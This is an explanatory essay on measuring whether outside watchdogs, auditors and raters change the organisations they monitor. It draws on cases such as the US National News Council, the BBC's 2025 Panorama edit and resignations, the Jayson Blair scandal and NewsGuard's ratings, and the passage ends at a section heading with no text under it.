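# How to judge whether outside watchdogs and auditors change the organisations they monitor

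## What do outside monitors do, and how has their success been measured?

An external monitor is a body outside an organisation's management that examines the organisation's conduct and reports on it. Examples include investigative newspapers, accountancy firms that audit company books, agencies that rate bonds, state factory inspectors, and groups that test artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most claim that the organisations they examine behave better as a result, and donors, clients and governments pay them partly because of that claim. The claim is hard to test because organisations rarely say why they changed, and many change for reasons unrelated to any report.

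Outside monitors differ in what they can do about the problems they find. A watchdog works from public information or complaints, without the organisation's consent, and puts pressure on it through publicity. A third-party auditor has access by contract or by law, checks the organisation against a stated standard, and can withhold a certificate that lenders, buyers or regulators want to see. Rating bodies publish grades, often without an invitation, and a bad grade costs the organisation money if investors or customers act on it. An official inspector can legally enter a site, order changes and sometimes impose a fine. An ombudsman, appointed by a government or institution to handle complaints, can investigate but can only recommend changes.

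Evaluators, who test AI models or the safeguards around them, depend mostly on access that the developer grants. That access lets them gather information but gives the developer no particular reason to act on what they find. A monitor that needs permission to work also has a motive to stay on good terms with whoever grants it. This is one route to capture, in which the monitor comes to serve the interests of the organisation it examines.

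### A watchdog with only publicity

A group of journalists and laypeople set up the US National News Council in 1973, when the press was under fire for its Vietnam and Watergate reporting, to hear complaints about news coverage. According to Shepard (1997), in *Going Public*, it started with a $100,000 grant from the Twentieth Century Fund, a foundation, and its panel had eight journalists and ten members of the public.

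The procedure gave news organisations a fair amount of protection. Complainants had to complain to the newspaper or broadcaster first and give up the right to sue. According to Time's *Watchdog Without a Bite*, they also promised not to go to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters. Staff then investigated and the council voted, but a paper that lost did not have to print the verdict.

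Some of the biggest outlets still opposed the council. The New York Times announced that it would give the council no information or explanations, arguing that such judgments "would encourage an atmosphere of regulation". ABC refused to cooperate, and the Washington Post was hostile. CBS News was the main supporter among the networks, and its former president, Richard Salant, later ran the council. Harsh verdicts can't explain the hostility, since the council took up only 242 complaints, about a fifth of those it received, and upheld 82. Ralph Otwell, a former Chicago Sun-Times editor who sat on the council, told Shepard that "the only weapon we had was publicity", and that the Times and the Post had weakened it by refusing to carry stories about the council.

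Many papers did not print the findings, complaints fell, and the funding slowly ran out. The council voted to close on 22 March 1984. When Robert MacNeil asked the next evening, on The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, whether it had been ineffectual, Salant agreed that it had been, and blamed mostly the indifference and hostility of the press. Brotman (2025), in *The Trust Imperative*, adds a second cause, the council's reliance on a few foundation grants. Brotman was once a fellow at the council and wants to revive it, so this is a sympathetic account.

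State-level councils give a rough check on how much the press's cooperation mattered. Minnesota's newspaper association founded that state's council in 1970, and nearly all the state's news organisations took part. It closed in January 2011 because of a recession and a steady fall in complaints, according to Masters (2011) in *Fading Away*. In Washington state, outlets were often reluctant to take part or refused outright (Poynter, 2014), and the council held 10 public hearings in 15 years (iMediaEthics, *Last News Council in the U.S. Closes Next Month*). These are only two councils, but cooperation does seem to have helped Minnesota's last longer and hear more cases.

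It is less clear whether the publicity changed anybody. In 1996 the Minnesota council voted 19 to 2 that the television station WCCO had given a distorted picture of safety at Northwest Airlines, and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* took the story to a national audience. The station then ran a poll, and its general manager told Shepard that the results indicated no damage from the verdict.

### From report to less harm

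A monitor's report has to set off a chain of events before it benefits anyone: a response, changed rules, changed conduct and less harm. The response is whatever the organisation, or somebody with power over it, does first, such as a statement, an inquiry, a hearing or a dismissal. Changed rules are new policies, standards or laws. Changed conduct means that people in the organisation do their everyday work differently. Harm falls only if the new conduct addresses what was hurting people.

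A watchdog's work can fail to bring change at any stage. The News Council's cases often got no further than the report. Panax, a newspaper chain whose owner the council had denounced for "autocratic ownership", stopped talking to it, according to a press report of the time, *Panax blasts 'lynch-law justice' of news council; breaks off contact*. Other reports get a response but little else. In 2014 ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, published a report that other outlets quoted and civil rights groups cited in support of police reform. A month later a grand jury in Ferguson, Missouri, declined to indict the officer who had shot Michael Brown. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Can We Measure Media Impact?* uses the episode to show the limits of coverage, though one grand jury's decision is a harsh test of any report.

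An organisation can also change its rules without changing its everyday practice, which researchers call decoupling. Des Rosiers (2014), in *An Evaluation Model for Non-Governmental Organizations Engaged in Advocacy*, borrows a related term from the study of social movements, "symbolic reassurance", for a gesture that calms critics but leaves the problem unsolved.

The best-known scheme for tracking the effects of investigative journalism comes from the book *The Journalism of Outrage*. Anya Schiffrin and Dylan Groves summarise it in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Measuring Journalism's Impact*. Impact begins with an individual phase, such as a corrupt policeman losing his job, followed by a deliberative phase of hearings and inquiries, then a substantive phase, when a law or policy changes. The scheme tracks these responses and rule changes, but not whether behaviour changed,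 such as whether the police stopped taking bribes.

A monitor's effect is the difference between what the organisation did and the counterfactual, which is what it would have done had the monitor not acted. In December 2012 McGill University in Montreal announced a protocol to regulate protests on campus. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wrote a letter objecting, the letter became public, and the next day the university withdrew the protocol. Des Rosiers, then the association's general counsel, concedes that many factors could explain the withdrawal. If anger among students and professors would have led the university to withdraw the protocol that week anyway, the letter had very little effect.

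It is similarly hard to tell, on a larger scale, how much the News Council improved the press. James Squires, editor of the Chicago Tribune and a critic of the council, told the NewsHour that newspapers had grown more concerned about accuracy over the decade and that the council had had some positive effect. Salant thought the press was better than it had ever been. Time magazine attributed the improvement to editors' own standards and pressure from a dissatisfied public. None of them had a comparison that could show how much the council had contributed, such as similar newspapers that no council monitored.

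### What newsrooms count

Journalists have put a lot of work into listing signs of success, largely because their funders wanted them to. Foundations supplied 58 per cent of US nonprofit news revenue in 2013, according to a Knight Foundation report cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Case for Media Impact*. Some large foundations were used to paying for services, whose results are easier to count. The number of vaccinations given, for example, is much easier to count than the effect of a series of articles about vaccination.

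Many newsrooms judge their success by a short list of criteria. The Marshall Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers criminal justice, uses three: whether its reporting helped change a law, policy or practice, whether it gave advocates and experts useful information, and whether it set a higher standard and inspired other media to cover criminal justice better. *When it's time to brag about your work*, a February 2026 Reynolds Journalism Institute guide by Nicole Lewis and Lam Vo, compares the methods of five nonprofit newsrooms, including the Marshall Project and ProPublica. It sorts their results into seven categories, from new legislation to help for a single person. The categories are loose. The guide's example of "institutional change" is an FBI investigation into a New York City official, which is only a response on the chain above. Its transparency category includes a firmer example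 of change. After repeated questions from the Marshall Project, Missouri's prison department published comprehensive annual death totals for the first time.

At the other extreme, one list has 88 indicators, which GIJN rounds to "roughly 90 different ways to measure impact". Schiffrin, who directs a media programme at Columbia University, explained in Report for the World's *The Impact Matrix* (2025) that the team built the list from existing research, including the *Journalism of Outrage* phases and an earlier typology by a colleague, Lindsay Green-Barber. The academic version, *Understanding journalism impact* (2025), covers effects on journalists and the profession as well as on the outside world, so a reporter learning data analysis on a project counts as impact. Schiffrin never expected anyone to use all 88 indicators, and most newsrooms use a few.

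A newsroom that chooses from a long list of indicators after publication will nearly always find one that changed. It can avoid this by saying beforehand what should happen and how. Pulitzer Center (2026) asks journalists to do roughly that, by deciding at the outset what public purpose a story serves and how it might achieve it. The Center adds that this does not oblige reporters to do advocacy or control outcomes. Tow Center researchers at Columbia, who built a tool for tracking impact, likewise found that measurement only works once an organisation has identified its goals.

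Much of the evidence also comes from newsrooms. Schiffrin's team surveyed media outlets that had worked on the Pandora Papers, a 2021 investigation of offshore finance coordinated by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Of 39 outlets, 33 reported notable responses from their audiences. In a separate survey of newsrooms that Report for the World supports, 70 per cent said their reporting had shifted audience perceptions. These are editors' beliefs about their own readers, and the editors have an incentive to report success because they need to renew their grants.

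Audience figures measure the wrong thing, although they look more objective. *Non-Profit Journalism*, a white paper by Tofel, then president of ProPublica, argues that reach is not impact and separates three terms using definitions from the Gates Foundation. Outputs are the direct, early results of the work, such as stories and page views. Outcomes are observable intermediate changes that may lead to impacts, the lasting changes at the end. Tofel's best example is a 2010 investigation by ProPublica and the broadcaster NPR into the Pentagon's neglect of brain injuries among troops. NPR's programmes had many millions of listeners, but by Tofel's account the Pentagon changed its policies only after the stories appeared in *Stars and Stripes*, a military newspaper with about 300,000 readers, because senior officers read it. The order of events fits that explanation, but the Pentagon might have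 been slowly changing its position anyway.

Real changes are so rare that few newsrooms could compare one year's count with the next. The Tow Center researchers quote Jonathan Stray's question: "how many times last month did your newsroom get a corrupt official fired?" Newsrooms also don't hear about every change. ICIJ's stories run in many countries and languages through partner outlets, and Columbia Journalism Review found that ICIJ never learns of much of the local change they lead to. The totals that newsrooms publish may be too high, because they include changes that would have happened anyway, or too low, because they miss changes far from the office.

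James T. Hamilton, an economist at Stanford, has gone furthest along the chain by estimating the monetary value of the harm that stories prevent. According to the American Press Institute, he estimates that each dollar spent on an investigative story can bring more than $100 in benefits to society. His estimates rest on a few case studies, so they may not be typical, and in European Journalism Observatory's *The new tool helping outlets measure the impact of investigative journalism* (2023), Schiffrin's team call a cost-benefit analysis of investigative journalism as a whole "pretty much impossible". Such an analysis should also count the stories that outlets give up. Of 55 outlets that worked on the Pandora Papers, 16 said that the project had kept them from other stories, including ones on local corruption and human trafficking.

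### Judging the monitor instead of the change

When it is hard to credit a monitor with change, one option is to judge it by things it controls. Des Rosiers does this for groups that campaign on civil liberties, in a model published in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal* that evaluates their legitimacy and effectiveness. Legitimacy depends on transparency about funding and decisions, independence that the group can demonstrate (for instance, by criticising governments of every party), and expertise. Expertise means getting the facts right and being able to explain to the public, not just to lawyers, why a breach matters.

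Des Rosiers would ideally measure a group's effectiveness by the changes in law, opinion or practice it had caused. But Des Rosiers accepts the argument of Scott Calnan, who studied human rights groups in the United States, Britain and Germany, that a clean causal link usually can't be found because advocacy works at the margins and in small steps. Des Rosiers instead asks groups to examine their own strategy openly and connect short-term fights to long-term goals. Calnan offers something closer to a test, which is to look at how the state receives and uses a group's criticisms, and then at whether officials come to believe in the norm behind them.

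Legitimacy is practical to assess, since an outsider can check most of it from public documents, but it is a poor guide to effect. The News Council had a mixed panel, held open hearings and ruled for the press two times in three, yet its own president called it ineffectual. Legitimacy gives readers grounds for trusting a monitor's findings, but the organisation being monitored can ignore trustworthy findings as easily as any others.

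Researchers disagree about whether a monitor's effect depends more on its own abilities or on its surroundings. Calnan concluded that a group's organisational abilities matter more. Schiffrin puts more weight on surroundings, saying in the Report for the World interview that journalism tends to have impact where there is a system capable of redress, working courts or regulators, an active civil society, people in power who are willing to reform, and preferably some democracy. An editor in India told Schiffrin and Groves that officials there no longer respond to the newspaper's work at all. Calnan's three countries all have independent courts and a free press, so the surroundings varied too little in that study to show how much they matter. Schiffrin's list is the safer guide for comparing monitors, because a raw count of reforms will make a monitor look more effective if its targets were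 already inclined to listen.

### The measures side by side

The table lists the main observable signs people use to judge whether a monitor changed an organisation, and the furthest link in the chain that each can establish on its own.

| Measure | What to look for | Furthest link reached | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel changes | Someone resigns, or the organisation disciplines or dismisses them | Response | *The Journalism of Outrage*; Reynolds Journalism Institute |
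| Reformed standards | The organisation rewrites a policy, code or procedure | Changed rules | The Marshall Project; Reynolds Journalism Institute |
| Adoption of the monitor's methods | The organisation, or others in its field, start doing the monitor's checks themselves | Changed rules, sometimes changed conduct | Near matches only: the Marshall Project; Des Rosiers on ombudsmen |
| Corrections | The organisation withdraws or amends a particular statement or decision | Changed conduct, in one case | In common use |
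| Recommendations carried out | The share of the monitor's recommendations that the organisation has put into effect (the implementation rate) | Changed rules or changed conduct, depending on the recommendation | In common use |
| Laws or sanctions | A legislature passes a law, or a court or regulator imposes a penalty | Changed rules for a law, response for a penalty | *The Journalism of Outrage*; the Marshall Project; Reynolds Journalism Institute |
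| Deterrence | Misconduct that never happens because the organisation expects to be caught | Changed conduct, with no report needed | In common use |
| Reduced harm | Fewer injuries, smaller losses, fewer wrongful decisions | Less harm | Hamilton, via the American Press Institute |

Lewis and Vo ask in a single question whether the institution improved its policies, changed its business practices, or disciplined or fired a bad actor. Combining these hides the difference between personnel changes and reformed standards, since a dismissal may leave every policy unchanged.

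No source covers adoption of the monitor's methods as clearly. The Marshall Project and the other newsrooms count imitation by other news outlets that pick up their coverage, not by the organisations they examine. The writing on ombudsmen that Des Rosiers reviews comes closer, since one of its tests of success is whether a government becomes able to correct its own mistakes without an outside complaint. Marten Oosting therefore asked whether every ombudsman should try to become unnecessary. In 1996 the *60 Minutes* reporter Mike Wallace similarly gave the News Council a good share of the credit for the ombudsmen that some news organisations had since appointed.

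Deterrence is the hardest of the eight measures to observe. A monitor that deterred all misconduct would have no scandals to publish, no dismissals to point to and no recommendations to make, so it would look useless on most of the other measures. Economists and political scientists study deterrence with natural experiments and large datasets, and GIJN reports that such studies link the presence of news outlets to less corruption and better governance. That is evidence about having a press at all, so a donor can't use it to work out what one particular watchdog has prevented.

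## Do resignations and dismissals show that a watchdog worked?

When an executive leaves soon after a critical report, most people credit the report, and there are good reasons to take departures seriously. They are public and dated, so anyone can check that they came after the report. The organisation loses experience and usually spends months looking for a successor, whereas a statement of regret takes almost no effort. Departures are also hard to fake, because a company can ignore its new code of conduct, but an editor who has left no longer decides what goes on air.

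Departures may also improve conduct. The person who left can't repeat the offence, and those who remain may take more care. Economists studying Brazil's audits of local government have tried to separate these two effects. But a departure is only a response, and what it changes depends on what the organisation does next. The BBC, which lost its two most senior news executives on one day in November 2025, is a good test because much of the argument took place in public.

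### The Prescott memo

Michael Prescott, a former political editor of the Sunday Times who had moved into public relations, spent three years as an outside adviser to the BBC's editorial guidelines and standards committee. The committee, made up of board members, examines whether the broadcaster's journalism is accurate and impartial. Prescott's post grew out of a 2021 inquiry, which found that the reporter Martin Bashir had used deceit to get a 1995 interview with Diana, Princess of Wales. A review by Nicholas Serota then made 39 recommendations, including outside advisers and long "thematic reviews" of how the BBC covers whole subjects. The fullest account of what happened next is the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC* (2025), the transcript of MPs' hearing on 24 November 2025.

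In October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* joined two separate passages of the speech that Donald Trump gave before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which made it seem that he had called directly for violence. The programme drew no complaints at the time, according to Barnett (2025), in *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis*. Prescott thought it one-sided and asked the committee's researcher, the former BBC reporter David Grossman, to look into it. Grossman spotted the join, which Prescott had missed, and reported it in January 2025. In May the news managers replied in writing that they saw no problem, and the committee let the matter drop.

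Prescott left in June and later sent the board a 19-page memo about this and other failings. He thought the board was not taking it seriously enough, so he sent it to the government's culture department and Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator. It appeared in the Daily Telegraph about six days later.

The sequence shows unusually clearly what publicity adds. The board discussed the private memo in October and agreed that the BBC's chair, Samir Shah, should invite Prescott to help improve the committee. After the Telegraph obtained the same memo, about 500 people complained, and within a week Shah apologised for an "error of judgement". MPs asked whether Trump's threat to sue had been the deciding factor. Shah pointed to the complaints instead, and admitted that in May the BBC had "wrongly let it rest" because nobody had complained formally. The apology, at least, was largely a result of the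 leak.

The resignations are harder to interpret. For several days the board argued with the news division about the wording of the apology. Deborah Turness, who ran BBC News, was ready to apologise for the lack of a visible break between the two clips, but Shah and another board member, Caroline Thomson, wanted to admit that the edit had misled viewers about what Trump said. Turness and the director-general, Tim Davie, both resigned on 9 November (Martin, 2025, *BBC bosses resign amid fury over Trump documentary edit*). Shah called Turness's decision honourable but tried hard to keep Davie. He said in a letter that the whole board had backed Davie (quoted in Cooper-Fiske, 2025, *BBC chairman Samir Shah says Tim Davie had board’s ‘unanimous’ support*).

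### What Prescott wanted instead

Prescott did not count the resignations as a success, although he had more reason to than anyone. He told MPs he had never expected them and had hoped someone senior at Ofcom or the culture department would have a quiet word with the BBC. He thought the resignations were unnecessary if the BBC had a plan to tackle its problems as systemic ones, and he called Davie's departure "a bit of a tragedy".

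Prescott's complaint was about follow-through. An early thematic review, on how the BBC covers tax and public spending, had recommended that presenters routinely ask anyone calling for more spending what the trade-off would be. Prescott asked whether programmes would have a checklist. He remembered being told not to worry, because everyone at the BBC had read the report. He then asked people he knew there, from a junior sub-editor to very senior staff, and none of them had read it. This is anecdotal evidence from one man's acquaintances, but with a checklist someone could have measured conduct directly by counting how often presenters asked the question.

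Prescott thought the BBC replaced people to avoid this sort of work. He said its idea of dealing with a problem "was to change the editors around and tweak the written guidelines". He also said that "switching out an editor or two is not enough" at BBC Arabic, which by then was apologising for about two articles a week.

Caroline Daniel, a former Financial Times journalist and the other outside adviser, sat on the same committee and disagreed. She told MPs that the BBC took impartiality extremely seriously and did act. After the review of immigration coverage, for example, its lead author, Madeleine Sumption, spent another year advising BBC journalists around the country.

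The two advisers' most useful disagreement was over a story that neither defended. For a whole day the BBC had wrongly reported that insurers were charging people from ethnic minorities more because of their ethnicity. Daniel said the BBC had responded with training in probability and economics and had brought new people into its data team. Prescott wanted an investigation of every stage at which an editor could have stopped the story. Shah said the BBC had taken it down within six days, although Robbie Gibb, another board member, conceded that "quite a while" had passed between Prescott's first email and a proper discussion in committee. Prescott may be right that the BBC never found out how so many editors missed the error, but the changes Daniel listed were real, and they happened without anyone at the top having to leave.

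In a letter to MPs published by The Independent, Shah described the memo as a "personal account" that left out much of what the BBC had done, including formal disciplinary measures. Poor communication may explain part of the disagreement. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Thomson told MPs that the BBC had taken a lot of action at BBC Arabic but that nobody had told the committee or the board.

The resignations fit neither account well. If Daniel and Shah are right, two leaders left over faults that, apart from the *Panorama* edit, the BBC was already fixing, whereas on Prescott's account most of the faults remained after they left.

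### The allegation of a political campaign

Counting a resignation as a watchdog's success assumes that the watchdog was right, or at least acting in good faith. Many people doubted that in this case. Barnett blames political meddling for the crisis, and the Media Reform Coalition's *BBC governance needs urgent and radical reform* alleges "direct political interference". The Coalition and other critics point to Gibb, a former communications director for the Conservative prime minister Theresa May. Gibb is a friend of Prescott's and sat on the panel that interviewed him for the adviser's post. Columbia Journalism Review repeats a claim in The Observer that Gibb had talked of wanting to "blow the place up" if he didn't get his way at the BBC.

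Gibb told MPs that talk of a coup was "complete nonsense" (Radio Royal, *Reports of BBC coup complete nonsense, board member tells MPs*). Prescott denied any party-political motive and said he had no idea who had leaked the memo. He also said that the interview panel had four members, one of them from human resources, and that the whole committee had chosen nearly all the subjects Grossman examined.

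The memo has weaknesses regardless of the motives behind it. According to a critique on the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru, it gives no method, sample or time frame. Prescott also left out Grossman's description of the BBC's US election coverage as "generally excellent" because he wanted the board to act. The *Panorama* edit was still misleading. But enough pressure can force out an executive whether or not the charges are fair, so the resignations are not evidence for the rest of the memo.

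### The BBC a year later

The BBC published two reviews on 19 December 2025. In the first, Peter Johnston, its director of editorial complaints, concluded that the BBC's editing guidelines needed no change, according to Nation.Cymru's *BBC’s editing guidelines can remain unaltered in wake of Trump edit* (2025). That is reasonable, because the guidelines already told programme makers not to join shots in a way that misleads viewers. Johnston also found that the BBC had done more than Prescott acknowledged.

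The second review dealt with the standards committee. The BBC said that the committee would concentrate on major editorial risks and look more deeply at possible systemic problems, while staff would settle individual queries promptly at the right level. On paper, this addresses much of Prescott's complaint. The overhaul should not be credited to the resignations, because Shah had ordered a review of how the committee worked in June 2025, months before the leak. Shah also promised that the board would revisit every item in the memo and announced a new executive editor for quality and standards, IBC reported.

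The changes of personnel were less sweeping than they looked. Matt Brittin, a former Google executive, became director-general in May 2026, but the BBC chose familiar people to run news. Prescott's memo had described both Turness and her deputy, Jonathan Munro, as defensive, but only Turness left. The BBC put Munro in charge of news for 11 months, after which he returned to his old posts. The permanent successor, Rachel Jupp, may well prove a good choice, but she was also a familiar figure, having edited *Panorama* from 2016 to 2020, before the disputed programme, according to Press Gazette's *Ex-Panorama editor Rachel Jupp named next BBC News boss*.

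It is harder to say what changed on air. The BBC examines its output mainly through thematic reviews, and the departures don't seem to have sped these up. A review of how the BBC portrays different communities came out in January 2026 with a list of actions (Advanced Television, *BBC outlines actions on authentic representation*, 2026). Another will cover the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, one of the main subjects of the memo. The BBC announced it in early 2025 but took nearly 21 months to name a chair, Jonathan Stephens (Katz, *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage*, 2026). It should take about another year.

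Audience surveys can't settle the matter either. In Ofcom's latest annual report, only 54 per cent of people who use BBC news rated it highly for impartiality, compared with 65 per cent for accuracy, according to RadioToday's *Ofcom warns BBC over trust and major savings* (2026). The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found that the share of adults who thought BBC News effective at providing trustworthy news had fallen from 63 to 55 per cent. But confidence in news is falling elsewhere too, and the BBC has been cutting its budget. The auditors reported that the BBC could not tell whether the cuts had contributed to the fall, according to informitv's *BBC is saving money but at what cost?* (2026). The scandal may also have lowered trust, even if the journalism improved.

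The BBC's longer history gives little reason to expect much from a resignation alone. Greg Dyke left as director-general in 2004, after the Hutton inquiry criticised a BBC report about the government's case for war in Iraq. George Entwistle resigned in 2012 after 54 days in the job. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, that crisis arose from two failures at the programme *Newsnight*, which dropped an investigation into child abuse by the presenter Jimmy Savile and then broadcast a report that led people to accuse a politician wrongly. Counting Davie, three of the six permanent directors-general since 2000 have resigned at least partly over the BBC's journalism. *Newsnight* had also edited Trump's speech misleadingly in 2022, ten years after Entwistle left. The earlier departures did not prevent further failures, but they may still have had some effect, since the failures were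 all different and a broadcaster of this size will always make mistakes.

### CBS and The New York Times

Two American cases are old enough to show which changes lasted. In September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast a report by Dan Rather that George W. Bush had received favourable treatment in the Texas Air National Guard during the Vietnam War. It relied partly on memos that CBS had not properly authenticated, and bloggers questioned their typography within hours. CBS defended the story for 12 days before admitting it couldn't vouch for the documents. It then asked Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press, to investigate.

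In its January 2005 report, the panel blamed a rush to get the story on air and a stubborn defence of it afterwards. CBS dismissed the producer, Mary Mapes, and asked three executives to resign. On the panel's advice, it also made a senior executive, Linda Mason, responsible for standards. Andrew Heyward, the president of CBS News, stayed for most of another year. Rather, who had stepped down as anchor in March 2005, later sued CBS, claiming it had made him a scapegoat, and a New York appeals court threw out the case.

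CBS handled the sequence better than the BBC by commissioning and publishing an account of who had done what before it decided who should go, so outsiders could judge whether the punishments matched the faults. At the BBC, Davie and Turness resigned about six weeks before Johnston's review came out, and at the hearing Prescott still didn't know whether the edit had been an accident or made by someone under pressure.

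The standards job at CBS survived, but it did not prevent journalists from again trusting a source they should have tested. In 2013 *60 Minutes* broadcast a security contractor's false account of the 2012 attack on the US mission in Benghazi, Libya. Al Ortiz, who by then oversaw standards, found that the team had not used the wider resources of CBS News to check his story. One such failure in nine years doesn't show that the job was useless, since nobody can count the stories that its holders stopped.

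Another newspaper acted as the watchdog for The New York Times. In April 2003 the San Antonio Express-News complained that Jayson Blair, a young Times reporter, had copied one of its stories. Blair resigned, and on 11 May the Times published its own long investigation, which found problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written since he began covering national stories the previous October. The executive editor, Howell Raines, and the managing editor, Gerald Boyd, resigned on 5 June.

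Blair's fabrications were only part of the reason for those two resignations. Many reporters resented Raines's management, and said so at a staff meeting in May where he insisted on staying. He might have kept his job if the newsroom had liked him. The paper had also missed a chance to act a year before the scandal, when the metropolitan editor, Jonathan Landman, emailed colleagues that they had to stop Blair writing for the Times. The failure lay partly in how editors passed on warnings, and replacing the editors would not fix that by itself.

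The more useful change came from a staff committee led by Allan Siegal, a senior editor. On its advice, the Times appointed a standards editor and a public editor, who investigated readers' complaints and criticised the paper in its own pages. Daniel Okrent, the first public editor, criticised the Times in 2004 for its credulous reporting on Iraqi weapons. In late 2015 Margaret Sullivan, a later public editor, called for systemic change after a false front-page story that relied on anonymous sources. A few months later the Times tightened its rules on such sources. The paper abolished the public editor post in 2017. Its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., argued that readers and social media users now served as the watchdog.

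The public editor examined the paper for more than 13 years, while the resignations took place in a day. A score based on departures would show a success in 2003 and nothing in 2016 or 2017, although the tighter sourcing rules and the loss of the public editor probably mattered more to readers than the two editors' resignations.

### Why departures mislead

Organisations choose who leaves, and they have incentives to choose the wrong person. A dismissal is quick and lets reporters end the story, while finding out why several layers of editors missed an error takes months and may embarrass people who still work there. The person dismissed can therefore be a scapegoat, blamed for a fault in how the organisation works. A scapegoat may still have done something wrong, as Mapes did when she put unverified documents on air. The test is whether the next person in the job, with the same deadlines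 and checks, would be likely to make the same mistake.

People also leave for other reasons. Shah told MPs that the edit was one factor among many in Davie's decision. The MPs' chair, Caroline Dinenage, counted three resignations that followed from the memo, but the third person, board member Shumeet Banerji, left over "governance issues" at the top, according to Dawn's *MPs quiz senior figures about BBC’s troubles*. The BBC's own media editor read that as a criticism of Shah, so it is odd to attribute Banerji's resignation to the memo. Some departures are even evidence against a monitor's influence, as when OpenAI dismissed staff over their contact with evaluators.

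Some departures will look like successes by chance alone. If chief executives stay five years on average, about one in 20 will leave in any three-month period. A watchdog that reports on 40 organisations a year would therefore see about two of their chief executives leave within three months of its reports, even if the reports had no effect. The sudden exits at the BBC and CBS were plainly not coincidences, but a watchdog's annual total may include several departures that would have happened anyway.

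Improvement after a departure can be just as misleading. Organisations tend to dismiss people after their worst failures, and an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one whoever is in charge. If a newsroom fabricates no stories in the year after it sacks an editor, the sacking may be the reason, or the newsroom may simply have returned to normal. Comparing it with similar newsrooms that kept their editors would help, but there are rarely enough of them.

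Counting resignations also changes what monitors look for. A watchdog whose donors use this measure will prefer stories with a culprit to stories about training, staffing or how complaints travel through an organisation. Coverage of the Prescott memo followed the same pattern without any such reward. Prescott felt most strongly about the insurance story, in which many people had each failed a little, and regretted that so much attention went to the *Panorama* edit.

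The BBC could have corrected the edit in May 2025, when its standards committee had Grossman's findings. Viewers would have learned the truth six months sooner, and Davie and Turness would probably have kept their jobs. That would have been a better result for nearly everyone, but it would not have shown up in a count of resignations.

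## Do new rules, corrections and accepted recommendations show that conduct changed?

A new rule is usually better evidence of change than a resignation, because it concerns how people are meant to work. But people may not follow it. The *Panorama* edit, for example, went against guidelines the BBC already had. Monitors still rely heavily on new rules, corrections and accepted recommendations, because each leaves a record to count.

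### What 2,141 websites changed

One of the biggest counts comes from NewsGuard, which the journalist Steven Brill and the former Wall Street Journal publisher Gordon Crovitz launched in 2018. Its staff score news websites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors, labels opinion and names its owner. In 2022 sites with 60 points or more got a green rating and the rest got a red one. Readers see the ratings through a browser extension, and the company licenses them to search engines, social media companies and others.

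Before marking a site down, a NewsGuard journalist tells its managers what is missing and how to fix it. By October 2022, according to NewsGuard's *More Than 2,100 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2022), 2,141 of the 8,414 sites it had rated (25.4 per cent) had improved their practices after such contact.

NewsGuard gave 13 examples of mixed value. In six, the site only told readers more about who owned, ran or wrote for it. Three sites began to publish corrections, or to do so more consistently. Two addressed the criterion on opinion. One separated opinion from news, and the other, a financial site, told readers that all its coverage contains some opinion. The last two met the standard for gathering and presenting news responsibly. One of those, a French health site, did so by adding a note to its homeopathy stories saying that the science behind such treatments is unproven.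 That note is useful to readers, but the financial site seems to have met its criterion without changing any articles.

The total also counts each website separately, even when a single decision changed many of them. In January 2019, the total was just over 500, and hundreds of those sites belonged to GateHouse Media, a newspaper chain that had changed the template its local sites shared (NewsGuard, *More Than 500 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices*, 2019). A GateHouse executive spoke of 460 news brands, so one chain's decision may account for most of the 500.

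Brill said in 2022 that publishers had "'gamed' our system, but this is a feature, not a bug", since they could only score higher by adopting better practices. This is a fair defence for some of the criteria. If the aim is for readers to know who owns a website, an accurate ownership page achieves it, whatever the publisher's motive. But a corrections policy is a promise about what editors will do when somebody finds a mistake, and a publisher can post one without following it.

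NewsGuard's score doesn't separate changes in disclosure from changes in reporting very well. One left-leaning newsletter gained 25 points before NewsGuard had published its first rating, by disclosing its owner and political outlook and adding biographies of its writers. A gain that size would move a site on 50 points from red to green without any change in its reporting. Ratings can also rise when the site has done little. Nieman Lab reported that the Daily Mail's website went from red to green in early 2019 largely because NewsGuard decided it had been wrong about the site's headlines and its record on false stories.

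An independent study, *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025), found that NewsGuard's trustworthiness ratings had stayed relatively stable since 2022. It covered more than 11,000 sources in nine countries and found no evidence of bias against conservative outlets, according to a release from the Complexity Science Hub (2025), where several of the researchers work. These findings are reassuring for anyone who uses the ratings as data, but the stability counts somewhat against the idea that NewsGuard keeps pushing standards up, because steady improvement across the industry should appear as rising scores.

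The two findings are compatible, though. Some sites made their changes before NewsGuard published a first rating, so the database only held the higher score. Others may have gained a few points for adding an ownership page, which would hardly move an average across thousands of sites. The most likely explanation is that contact with NewsGuard prompted many publishers to make one round of fairly easy changes, mostly to what they disclose. NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, a page for publishers, still gives the share of sites that have changed something as "nearly 1/4".

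Nobody knows how many of those sites would have made the changes anyway. Google, Facebook and advertisers were also pressing publishers to be more transparent in these years. A comparison group would help, and there was a chance to build one when NewsGuard launched in Austria in August 2022 but did not cover Switzerland. A researcher could have recorded which Austrian and German-language Swiss sites had ownership pages and corrections policies that July, then checked both groups again a year later. If 25 per cent of the Austrian sites and 10 per cent of the Swiss ones had improved, NewsGuard could reasonably claim credit for about 15 percentage points. To learn about conduct as well, the researcher would have to collect errors that both groups had published and count how many each group corrected.

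### Why people adopt rules they don't follow

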